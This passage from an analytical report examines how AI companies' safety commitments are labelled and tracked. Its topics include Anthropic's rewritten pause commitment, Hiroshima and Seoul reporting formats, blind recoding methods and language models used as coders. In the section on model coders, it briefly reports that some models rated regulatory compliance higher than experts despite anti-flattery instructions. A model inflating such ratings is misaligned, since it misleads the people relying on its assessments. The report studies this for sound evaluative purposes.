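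Whether either result is "weak" or "adequate" depends on the threshold someone chooses. If 25% counts as adequate, Anthropic and OpenAI pass SaferAI's assessment. At 20%, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind also pass, and at 50% no company does. A combined table should therefore show the original scores instead of converting them to shared labels.

### The disagreements that remain

After allowing for all this, three conflicts are left.

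In one case, the institute and Google DeepMind disagree about whether the company has finished implementing its framework. The institute's grading sheet lists the framework as "in progress", but Google DeepMind selected "fully implemented" in its survey answer, which is printed in the same report. Both labels are for the same question in the same edition, with the same statuses available, so they cannot both be right.

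A clerical mistake seems more likely than a disagreement with the company, since the institute doesn't mention disagreeing and it accepted the equivalent answers from Anthropic and Meta. The survey appendix has at least one other mistake of this kind, an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro that is printed under OpenAI's name and is identical to Google DeepMind's. The reviewers received both the sheet and the survey, so some of them may have noticed the conflict.

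In its answer, Google DeepMind wrote that it had implemented everything "required by the policy and the risks we have detected", so it may not yet have built safeguards for risks it has not detected. That is a sensible way to run a policy with thresholds, since there is little point in building every protection years before a model needs it. But another company in the same position might have chosen "in progress". The institute could avoid this inconsistency by asking separately about safeguards that are due now and those that will be due later.

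Stelling and colleagues also disagree with the Index on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. They put Meta ahead because its framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. They attribute the Index's opposite ranking to its wider range of evidence. This explanation fits the overall grades but fits the frameworks domain less well, because there the institute used SaferAI's own indicators and underlying evidence, and reviewers still preferred Google DeepMind.

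Both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026, so the reviewers may have been right about the newer texts. The original gap was tiny. If Stelling and colleagues had given risk treatment twice the weight of every other dimension, Google DeepMind would have finished ahead of Meta, 21.6% to 21.0%. Readers can conclude little from the order of these two companies on either tracker.

The last conflict, over IBM and Samsung, is about what counts as a safety framework. Of the twenty signatories, Stelling and colleagues list twelve that published one and six that did not. They leave out IBM and Samsung, which METR found hard to classify and which were apparently treated as failures in another count. The Index covers neither company.

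IBM may therefore appear as a company that broke its promise, as a borderline case, or not at all, depending on the source. The researchers disagree about whether a summary of general AI governance can satisfy a promise about severe risks, so reading IBM's documents more carefully won't settle the question. The Seoul text includes a promise to set thresholds at which such risks become intolerable, so "unfulfilled" seems the better label for a summary without them. A blank cell is the worst of the three, since readers may take it to mean IBM never made the promise.

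## What happens to a label when the promise is rewritten?

A status label compares what a company did with what it promised. If the company rewrites the promise, the label can improve without any change in conduct. It can also stay at "met" for years while the company promises less and less.

Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 is a small example. When Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations late, it also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Here is the same round of tests under both rules:

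| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 3 months | 6 months |
| Time taken | 3 months and 3 days | 3 months and 3 days |
| Result | 3 days late | Almost 3 months early |
| Label | Missed | Met |

Anthropic had a decent reason for the change. It had used the extra days to improve the tests, and it thought the short interval led to rushed work. But someone who compared its conduct only with the new policy would not learn that it had missed a deadline.

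Anthropic listed three other shortfalls in the same update. It responded to the missing testing techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the other two shortfalls by changing the policy. It clarified an ambiguous rule about replacing tests, and it dropped a required sixfold buffer between current models and the next capability threshold because its methods could not measure one reliably. In total, three of the four shortfalls led to new wording, which was less demanding in two cases.

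SaferAI criticised this 2024 revision as a step backwards because it made the policy's thresholds and safeguards less specific. The change log confirms the loss of specificity. In it, Anthropic calls its new evaluation methods "less prescriptive" and explains that detailed methods can become outdated as research advances. That is true, but the change also makes failure harder to detect, because a coder can check whether a company left a sixfold buffer but would find it much harder to show that the company failed to give "informal estimates" of how future progress will affect its models.

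### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most important rewrite so far concerns Anthropic's promise to pause scaling (making its models more capable) or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The company made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called the commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

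The commitment had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. According to GovAI, the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

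This nearly reversed a 2023 footnote in which Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Yet the headline promise hardly changed. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the wider exception was in footnote 17. A coder who read only the summary would have recorded the same commitment as before.

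In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the general commitment with narrower ones. These apply to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
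- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until it matches their safety measures.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had but moved many of its more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Either situation would be hard to establish in a close race, since Anthropic would need good evidence about all its main competitors. The promises also depend on the disputed threshold for AI research, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic decides it crosses that threshold. Anthropic could therefore keep both promises for years without delaying anything. In that case "met" would be an accurate label, but "never triggered" would be equally accurate and more informative.

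### Was the change justified?

Anthropic gave three main reasons. It had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, so it could rarely prove to others that a model was dangerous. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place, and it cited a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

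Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic said it could instead have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That option would have been worse for anyone relying on labels, because Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and a perfect compliance record while promising much less than before.

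GovAI first viewed the change negatively but came to find it defensible. It thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. It also thought the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to stop work. Without that risk, Anthropic might be more honest about what its models can do. GovAI valued the new risk reports and roadmap, and preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would break or get around with a footnote.

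GovAI's analysis still raised serious concerns. Dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it would now lose less public trust by doing so. Other companies might weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Many people had also understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. In GovAI's view, Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

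The collective action problem is real, and Anthropic deserves credit for changing the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But it could have been plainer about what it was giving up. The word "pause" does not appear in its announcement. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it had committed to acceptable risk levels whatever other developers did, and that it no longer makes that commitment.

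### Scoring 2026 against the 2025 text

The consequences are clearer when Anthropic's conduct in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2, is compared with both versions of the policy.

| Question | May 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| How far must a model be from the next thresholds? | "Sufficiently far away" for existing safeguards to be appropriate | No required distance |
| What security applies at the AI research threshold? | At least enough to stop state-level attackers | No fixed level, but a list of security and monitoring projects |
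| What happens if safeguards fall short? | No training or deployment, unless Anthropic uses the exception | Delay in the two situations above |
| Probable label | Unmet, or exception used | Met |

The "unmet" label is a judgement, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. In August, Anthropic privately estimated that AI progress was just below the threshold of twice its earlier pace. GovAI notes that Anthropic had already used a similar doubling test to interpret the older threshold. It would be hard to call a model "sufficiently far away" from a threshold that the company thought it had almost reached. Meanwhile, Anthropic's work on extreme security had only recently moved beyond prototypes.

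The older threshold for advanced weapons might also have been a problem. In 2025, Anthropic counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" in a moderately resourced state weapons programme as one way to cross it. The expert exercises with Mythos 5.2 gave much more reassurance that the model couldn't replace experts than that it couldn't speed up their work.

The table shows only that "met" requires much less in 2026 than it did in 2025. It cannot show what would have happened under the old text, because Anthropic might have behaved differently, for example by spending more on security or using the exception.

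A rewrite can also leave an old label with nobody responsible for updating it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, its new policy dropped the threshold and the commitment to show that it had reduced the related risks to acceptable levels. A rewrite of that size must have begun well before February 10, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. But the last official label for AI R&D-4 is "not crossed", and Anthropic has no duty to revisit it.

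Anthropic published four more versions with smaller changes between April and July, and in three of them it revised the wording of a capability threshold. In April, for instance, it explained that the AI research threshold referred to twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. It called this a clarification. The threshold is probably harder to reach under this reading than under the other.

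### Pausing without a promise to pause

Anthropic has become a little more willing to talk about pausing since February. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its commitments did not cover.

Fortune (2026) reported on training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which some in the industry attributed to an open letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees. On November 30, Anthropic announced a further delay in training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the delay would last six weeks and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, might extend it if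 he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

The label "pause commitment withdrawn" therefore did not mean that Anthropic would never pause. But a voluntary delay differs from the old commitment, under which a pause would last until the required safeguards were ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing in 2026, so a tracker should record the delays as conduct and the withdrawn pledge as a change in what the company requires of itself.

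### Pause pledges at other companies

The Future of Life Institute reported in its summer 2026 Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios made the finding its headline and noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

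The finding is about four different changes:

| Company | What the Index reports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a unilateral pause commitment with conditions that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively voided pause commitments from earlier versions |
| Meta | Backslid on its pause commitments |

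Anthropic's own documents support its row. The account of Google DeepMind matches what Johnston noticed in early 2025, when Google wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on other companies. The Index is vaguest about Meta, where "backslid" could mean anything from a softer verb to a deleted promise. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so its change came well before Anthropic's. "Four companies retreated" is a fair summary of the reviewers' opinion, but it does not show that the four gave up equally much or did so at the same time. In its main recommendations, the institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments.

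The Index also shows that a company can keep its label after weakening its promise. Anthropic and Meta have its highest status for the Seoul commitments, "substantially implemented", and both are on the list of companies that weakened their pledges. Both can be true because the status covers only a company's current framework. If a company removes the hardest part of that framework, the share it has implemented may even go up.

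Conditional support for a pause has partly replaced the old pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI now say that the industry should be able to slow down or stop if necessary, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this support all depends on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms, and no company has promised to move first. A coder could not mark any company as having broken such a position, because none has to act until the others do.

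### The White House commitments page

A company can also take down a promise without withdrawing it. In March 2025, The Midas Project pointed out that Anthropic had removed its White House commitments from its website. Anthropic responded that it still held to them.

Anthropic's later documents support that answer, at least for a while. In the May 2025 version of its policy, it wrote that the policy helped satisfy both its White House and its Seoul commitments. The February 2026 version mentions neither. A company can keep a promise without repeating it in every document, so the omission isn't a withdrawal. But outsiders now have to rely on an old statement as evidence that Anthropic still accepts the commitments.

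A tracker that checked only whether the page existed would have wrongly marked the promise "withdrawn" in March 2025. It would also have missed the wider exception to the pause commitment, because that page was still online. When a page disappears, the tracker's maintainers should ask the company about it, and change the label only if the company says it has dropped the promise or acts as if it had.

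### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they wrote their first frameworks before anyone had experience with them, and that keeping a rule that produces worse tests would be foolish. The Seoul commitments allow signatories to change their approaches, provided they publicly explain the changes and the reasons for them. A tracker that penalized every revision would encourage companies to keep bad rules or to write rules too vague to ever need revising.

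To judge a revision, a coder needs the dated text from before and after it. Anthropic provides more of this than most outsiders might expect. It keeps old versions of its policy online and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of finished goals. However, Anthropic lists no marked-up comparison for version 3.0 of the policy, the revision that most needed one. A complete rewrite is hard to mark up, but a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would have shown what changed.

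The coder can then score the same conduct against both texts. If the label is the same, the revision has not changed it, though it may still matter later. If the company passes only under the new text, the coder needs to judge whether the new rule protects people at least as well as the old one. The change is a correction if it does and a retreat if it doesn't, even when the company had good reasons. A coder should record those reasons separately, because they help to decide whether the retreat was justified.

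| Revision | Main reason given | Old text | New text | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer evaluation interval | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Missed | Met | Probably a correction |
| No fixed sixfold buffer | Current methods cannot measure it | Missed | Hard to test | Reasonable, but outsiders lose a check |
| No general pause commitment | A lone pause may not reduce risk | Probably unmet | Met | Retreat, openly explained |

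The longer interval is an imperfect correction because models can improve a lot in six months. The tests have also become more thorough, which makes the longer interval look better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic's rule for its roadmap is that it should not lower a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. The rule does not apply to the policy itself, but it is a sensible test for changes to the policy. The pause revision passes only in part. Anthropic argued that the old commitment might not make the world safer even if the company kept it, but another of its reasons was that the higher safeguards were too hard to achieve alone.

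The Seoul commitments are a standard that no company can edit by itself. Each signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep severe risks below its thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 policy included that promise with an exception, while its 2026 policy includes it only for particular competitive situations. Permission to change one's approach to a commitment does not include permission to drop part of it, so "partial" now seems the right label for Anthropic on that component. A tracker that still showed "fulfilled" based on the 2025 text would overstate what the company promises today.

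## How often do labels overstate progress?

Nobody knows how often labels overstate progress. To find out, researchers would have to take a large sample of published labels and ask independent coders to label the same texts without seeing the published labels. No published study appears to have done this for AI safety commitments. Related studies give some idea of which way labels tend to err and how much the answer would depend on the coders.

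### How to measure it

The coders would need the original wording of each promise and the company's account of what it did, with the status line removed. Someone would also have to cut phrases such as "we consider this goal fulfilled", which give the label away. At least two coders would label each text by a rule fixed in advance and settle their disagreements before seeing the published labels. The researchers would then cross-tabulate the two sets. Here is an invented example with 40 labels:

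| | Blind coders: met | Blind coders: partial | Blind coders: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published: met | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Published: partial | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Published: unmet | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The coders confirmed 29 of the 40 labels. They found eight too strong (5 + 1 + 2) and three too weak (1 + 0 + 2), so the overstatement rate is 20% and the understatement rate is 7.5%. Researchers should report both rates, because the difference between them, 12.5 points, would be the same for a much less accurate tracker that overstated 35% of its labels and understated 22.5%.

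Six of the 20 "met" labels (30%) were too strong, a higher rate than for labels overall.

Coder error could explain some of the gap between the two rates. A coder who misjudges a text that deserves "met" can only rate it too low, so a tracker with many "met" labels will seem to overstate progress even if every label is right. If coders misjudged one text in ten at random, about two of the 20 "met" labels would look overstated, but fewer than one of the eight "unmet" labels would look understated. Having a second group of blind coders rate the texts independently would show how much of the gap came from coder error.

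Like any coding of a company's own account, the method cannot catch a false one.

### What three labels can show

Anthropic's three "Completed" roadmap goals show how little a few cases can establish. Suppose a coder judges one of the three labels too strong. A standard formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that would fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

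Here p is the observed share (1/3), n is the number of labels (3), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.974 ± 0.833) ÷ 2.281, or about 6% to 79%.

The estimated share of labels that overstate progress depends heavily on the coder's reading rule. The interval is 0% to 56% on the lenient reading, with none of the three labels judged too strong, and 21% to 94% on the strict reading, with two judged too strong.

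The real uncertainty is greater than even these ranges show, because the formula assumes a random sample. The three labels come from one company, which chose to publish far more about its goals than most companies do. Anyone coding from its archive also sees the word "Completed" before reading the update, which may bias their coding.

If about a third of labels overstate progress, researchers would need roughly 85 randomly chosen labels to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. Anthropic archived five goals in the roadmap's first nine months. At that pace, it would take the company more than 12 years to archive 85, so a useful study would have to pool labels from many companies.

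### Changelogs checked against the text

The closest thing to a blind recoding is a study of changelogs, which, like status labels, are a company's summary of a longer text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Companies had published some account of what they changed for eight of those revisions. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

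The companies clearly announced 140 of the 392 changes that mattered. For another 134, they named the general area but not the change or its direction, and they left out the remaining 118 altogether. They therefore failed to announce 64% of the changes if a vague mention counts as a failure, and 30% if it doesn't.

Some of the vague mentions come close to overstatement. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed the figure "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI research. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it went from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve. That was true, but it left out that the discussions would be less frequent, which most people would want to know.

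Zhu also found that companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one, if vague mentions don't count as announcements. If they do count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. Companies seem to have mentioned the areas where they weakened commitments about as often as the areas where they strengthened them, but to have been less clear about the weakening.

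These figures are not overstatement rates, because leaving something out of a changelog is different from claiming progress. They do show how much such a rate would depend on the middle category. After a second look at the disputed cases, the lower figure fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. The higher figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

### When companies contest their scores

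The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence on errors in labels that outsiders assign. Academic researchers, many of them at Stanford, score AI companies on 100 yes/no indicators of how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risk testing and model use. Two researchers score every indicator independently, and each company can then object to its scores before publication.

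| Edition | Scores assigned | Agreement before discussion | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | Eight of ten contested specific scores |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | Published new information on 16.6 indicators each, on average |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | Clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 indicators each, on average |

In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), eight companies contested 70 scores, an average of 8.75 each. The researchers left most of these scores unchanged, and the companies gained a net total of ten points, an average of 1.25 each.

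*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) involved more discussion with companies, which submitted their own reports and then exchanged emails and held video meetings with the researchers over several weeks. Companies could also publish new information during that time, so a higher score no longer meant that the first one had been wrong.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave companies one week for an initial response to their draft scores. Scores then rose by an average of 9.71 points out of 100, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The final average was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of the final points came after the first scoring. Presumably some of these points corrected mistakes and others rewarded new disclosures. The draft would have understated about 10% of its labels if all the points were corrections, and none if they all rewarded new disclosures.

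Only companies are invited to object to the draft. A company has every reason to contest a point it was wrongly denied but almost none to report one it got by mistake, so this process will remove understatement and leave most overstatement in place. The researchers could balance this by also sending the draft to each company's critics.

The two scorers disagreed on 138 indicators in 2025 and settled each one by discussion. They agreed on 89.4% of indicators, but most scores were zero, and two people who give out mostly zeros will often agree by chance. If both scorers awarded points at about the rate in the draft, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.75, which is good but less impressive than the raw agreement rate. Each indicator is also a simple yes-or-no question about public documents, so coders who have to decide whether a company partly kept a promise will probably agree less.

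### Safety claims checked against test results

Other researchers have checked whether the evidence companies publish supports their safety claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. Only 38% of the claims were well supported, and 20% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26% were well supported and 28% were unsubstantiated.

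The other 46% of safety claims fell into the middle category. Many of the model cards come from developers who never made the kinds of commitments that trackers follow.

Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained how their test results showed that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI concluded that its o3 model had not reached the High threshold for biological weapons, although o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth.

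Weak testing can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better techniques, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On a test of AI research, the score of Google DeepMind's model rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company allowed it several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges picking these examples by hand, so they show that large errors happen but not how often.

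In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) more systematically checked three reports from spring 2025 against a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two analysts worked independently before all three authors settled the results, and the companies could then object. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. No report satisfied the remaining seven, which include stating what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

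An accurate number can give the wrong impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no improvement, but it had used an easier multiple-choice version. When the test's creators later ran a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A blind coder working from OpenAI's report could not have seen this difference.

These checks mostly find unsupported labels, which do not necessarily overstate progress. Meta's reasoning about its cybersecurity tests was wrong, but according to Stein-Perlman the model did lack dangerous abilities. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model has not crossed a threshold from the claim that the tests were good enough to determine this. A coder could accept the first claim and reject the second.

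### Language models as coders

Hand-coding hundreds of long documents is slow, so a large blind recoding would probably use language models. This method is becoming easier to share. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate filings, includes coding instructions that anyone can paste into a model. The instructions require an exact quotation for every label, which makes invented evidence easy to catch, though a model can still quote the right sentence and misread it.

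Models tested as coders have made errors in both directions. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models rated how well 120 excerpts complied with the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' median for all but seven excerpts, but one point could easily separate "partial" from "met". Some models rated compliance higher than the experts did, even though their instructions were meant to discourage flattery.

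Model judges can also be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared them with human experts on whether answers satisfied the items in a checklist. When the experts said that an answer failed an item, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The models agreed much less often when the experts said that an item was satisfied, probably because the two groups treated partial fulfilment differently. The test used scientific work, so the result may not carry over to safety documents.

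Clear instructions probably matter a lot. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) found that model scores differed from human scores by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale, although the human scorers agreed closely with one another. The paper suggests that the gap came from a lack of worked examples and detailed scoring rules.

Zhu used a detailed codebook and much newer models, but the boundary around "partial" was still hard to apply consistently. Two Claude models coded a sample of changes without seeing Zhu's answers. In the cases where they had to choose between announced, partly announced and silent, their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. The two models' agreement with each other was 0.79.

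Adding more models might therefore not remove the error, because they may all draw the line in the same wrong place. Zhu may also have drawn it wrongly. Zhu changed 125 announcement codes after rechecking cases where the models' labels differed from the original codes, which suggests that models are useful for finding doubtful labels even if a person should make the final decision.

No person coded the documents independently of Zhu, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The results show no obvious bias towards Anthropic, which failed to announce 62% of its changes, compared with 66% for the other companies. A larger study should still include human coders and models from several developers.

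### Which way labels probably lean

Companies' labels for their own work probably overstate progress more often than they understate it. The company chooses the rule for assigning them, can say that the finished half of a project was all that was due, and has its reputation at stake. The Anthropic archive fits this pattern only loosely, because the label "Retired" understated a good deal of completed work.

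Outside trackers' labels can overstate progress too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for instance, rewarded an intention when they gave Mistral some credit for signing a promise it had not kept.

A strict yes/no rule can make labels understate progress. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a scoring sheet from the 2025 index, gives Anthropic zero for its data-processing methods. Anthropic named two methods but introduced them with "including", so the list might have been incomplete. Anthropic also got zero on the treatment of data workers, because it described their protections but not their pay. It would have earned that point by saying that it did not know about their working conditions.

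This is a defensible way to encourage companies to find out what they don't know, or at least to admit it. But on that indicator, a company that admits it knows nothing scores higher than one that discloses part of the answer. The zeros are fair labels for Anthropic's disclosure, but they would understate how well it treats workers if someone read them as labels for that.

Coders also miss documents. For six companies that had not submitted reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. Although the expert researchers had spent weeks looking, the agent found more relevant information than they did on an average of 13 indicators per company, or roughly one in eight. It found less on an average of eight indicators. Some of what the agent found was irrelevant, and extra information doesn't always change a score.

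Secrecy is harder to correct for, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. When a company said it was withholding a detail because it was sensitive, Reed and colleagues sensibly counted the detail as reported only if a third party had vouched for it. Without that condition, a company could get credit for any missing detail by calling it confidential. Giving no credit at all would penalise companies for careful security.

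Outsiders' first drafts probably understate what companies have done, at least when the rule is strict and a company's silence counts as failure. Companies then correct some of the understatements but leave the overstatements in place. A study that pooled company labels with outsiders' labels could find equal rates of overstatement and understatement even if both kinds of label were biased.

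## Which reporting formats keep partial compliance visible?

A reader can correct a misleading label only if the report around it has enough detail. To work out how far a company has kept a promise, someone needs to know which components it met, how far it got with the others, when it did the work, what evidence there is, and whether the promise changed along the way. The common formats differ in how much of this a reader can usually recover:

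| Format | Components met | Degree | Dates | Evidence | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text without a status | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Some links | No |
| Tick-box questionnaire | If each has its own box | Rarely | Reporting period | Some links | By comparing reports |
| Single label | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Percentage | No | On average | Sometimes | No | In the total only |
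| Component table with quotations | Yes | If the scores allow it | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Dated version archive | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label with a list of gaps | Yes, if the list is complete | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

### Text without a status

Anthropic describes its voluntary commitments on a Transparency Hub page last updated on July 23, 2026. The page has 20 groups of practices, each with a list of "related commitments" such as the G7 code or the Seoul commitments. Anthropic doesn't give a status for any commitment. It introduces the page as an account of "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments", but doesn't say which it is meeting and which it is working towards.

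This format lets Anthropic describe a practice in as much detail as it likes, without forcing a complicated record into one word. But readers have to do all the coding themselves, and the tags help little because each one refers to a whole set of promises. For example, five groups carry the tag for the Seoul commitments, and none identifies which Seoul promise it addresses. The page is least helpful on the promise to stop development in extreme cases. Anthropic narrowed its own pause commitment in February 2026, but on this page it writes only that it updated its policy "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk".

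Some of the wording is also hard to classify. Anthropic lists nine ways of assessing risk under the phrase "we may employ the following techniques", so a reader can't tell which it used for a particular model. On watermarking, it has worked with others "to explore and stay abreast of technological developments". Someone classifying this would probably infer that Claude's text has no watermark yet, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

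Text can overstate progress even without a label. Anthropic writes that its risk reports are "subject to review by independent external parties". Its policy requires outside review only in certain cases, so the phrase is true in a sense but will probably mislead most readers.

A company could game this format by describing a lot of activity beside a commitment without claiming to have kept it. It could also leave a commitment out. None of the 20 lists of related commitments includes the 2023 White House commitments, though Anthropic said in 2025 that it still held to them. The omission may be an oversight, but an empty row in a table would have been much easier to spot.

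### Open questions in the Hiroshima reports

The OECD's reporting scheme for the G7 code began with a questionnaire of 39 mostly open questions. One question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. A company could have answered that it tests some models thoroughly and others hardly at all.

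In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer to another page, usually a section of the Transparency Hub, and most of these add nothing else. Anthropic answered only a few questions directly, including one on staff training, where it wrote that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

Links like these save a company from writing the same thing twice, but they can stop working as evidence when the linked page changes. The questionnaire asked whether Anthropic had a programme to detect insider threats, and Anthropic pointed to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". By July 2026 the Hub had no section with that name, and its section on cybersecurity safeguards did not mention insiders. The programme may well still exist, but the report no longer leads readers to an answer. They could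 look for the 2025 text in Anthropic's half-yearly archives of the page.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues analysed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models.

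Their most important finding for partial compliance is that most organisations did not clearly distinguish practices they had implemented from those they were planning or piloting. A coder therefore can't tell whether a practice is in place or only intended, even when the answer is long and seems frank. Companies also described their red-teaming programmes without giving figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the programmes worked.

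Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the resources to give more, because they prefer to direct readers to documents they already control. The form also contributed to the lack of detail, because many of its questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which encourages a company to confirm that it has a policy and say nothing more.

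### Tick boxes in the new Hiroshima form

The OECD launched a second version of the form on May 28, 2026, and describes it as simpler and more structured (OECD, 2026). The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, most of which combine tick boxes with space for text. This should make reports easier to compare, but whether partial compliance is visible depends on how the OECD worded each set of boxes.

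The question on sharing risk reports with third parties keeps partial compliance visible. A company can answer that it both receives and shares them, only receives them, only shares them, or does neither. The answer identifies any missing half of the practice without needing a "partial" label.

The question on public documentation is much worse. It asks both whether an organisation publishes reports on its systems and whether non-technical readers can understand them, but the only answers are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". A company that publishes reports these readers cannot understand has no accurate answer to choose. The question on staff training offers the same three answers, so a company that has trained half of the relevant staff must either overstate or understate what it has done.

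The lists of practices hide differences in degree. A company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" whether it paid outsiders to attack one model for a week or does this before every release. An empty box is also ambiguous, because the company may not follow the practice, may not need to, or may have chosen to describe it elsewhere.

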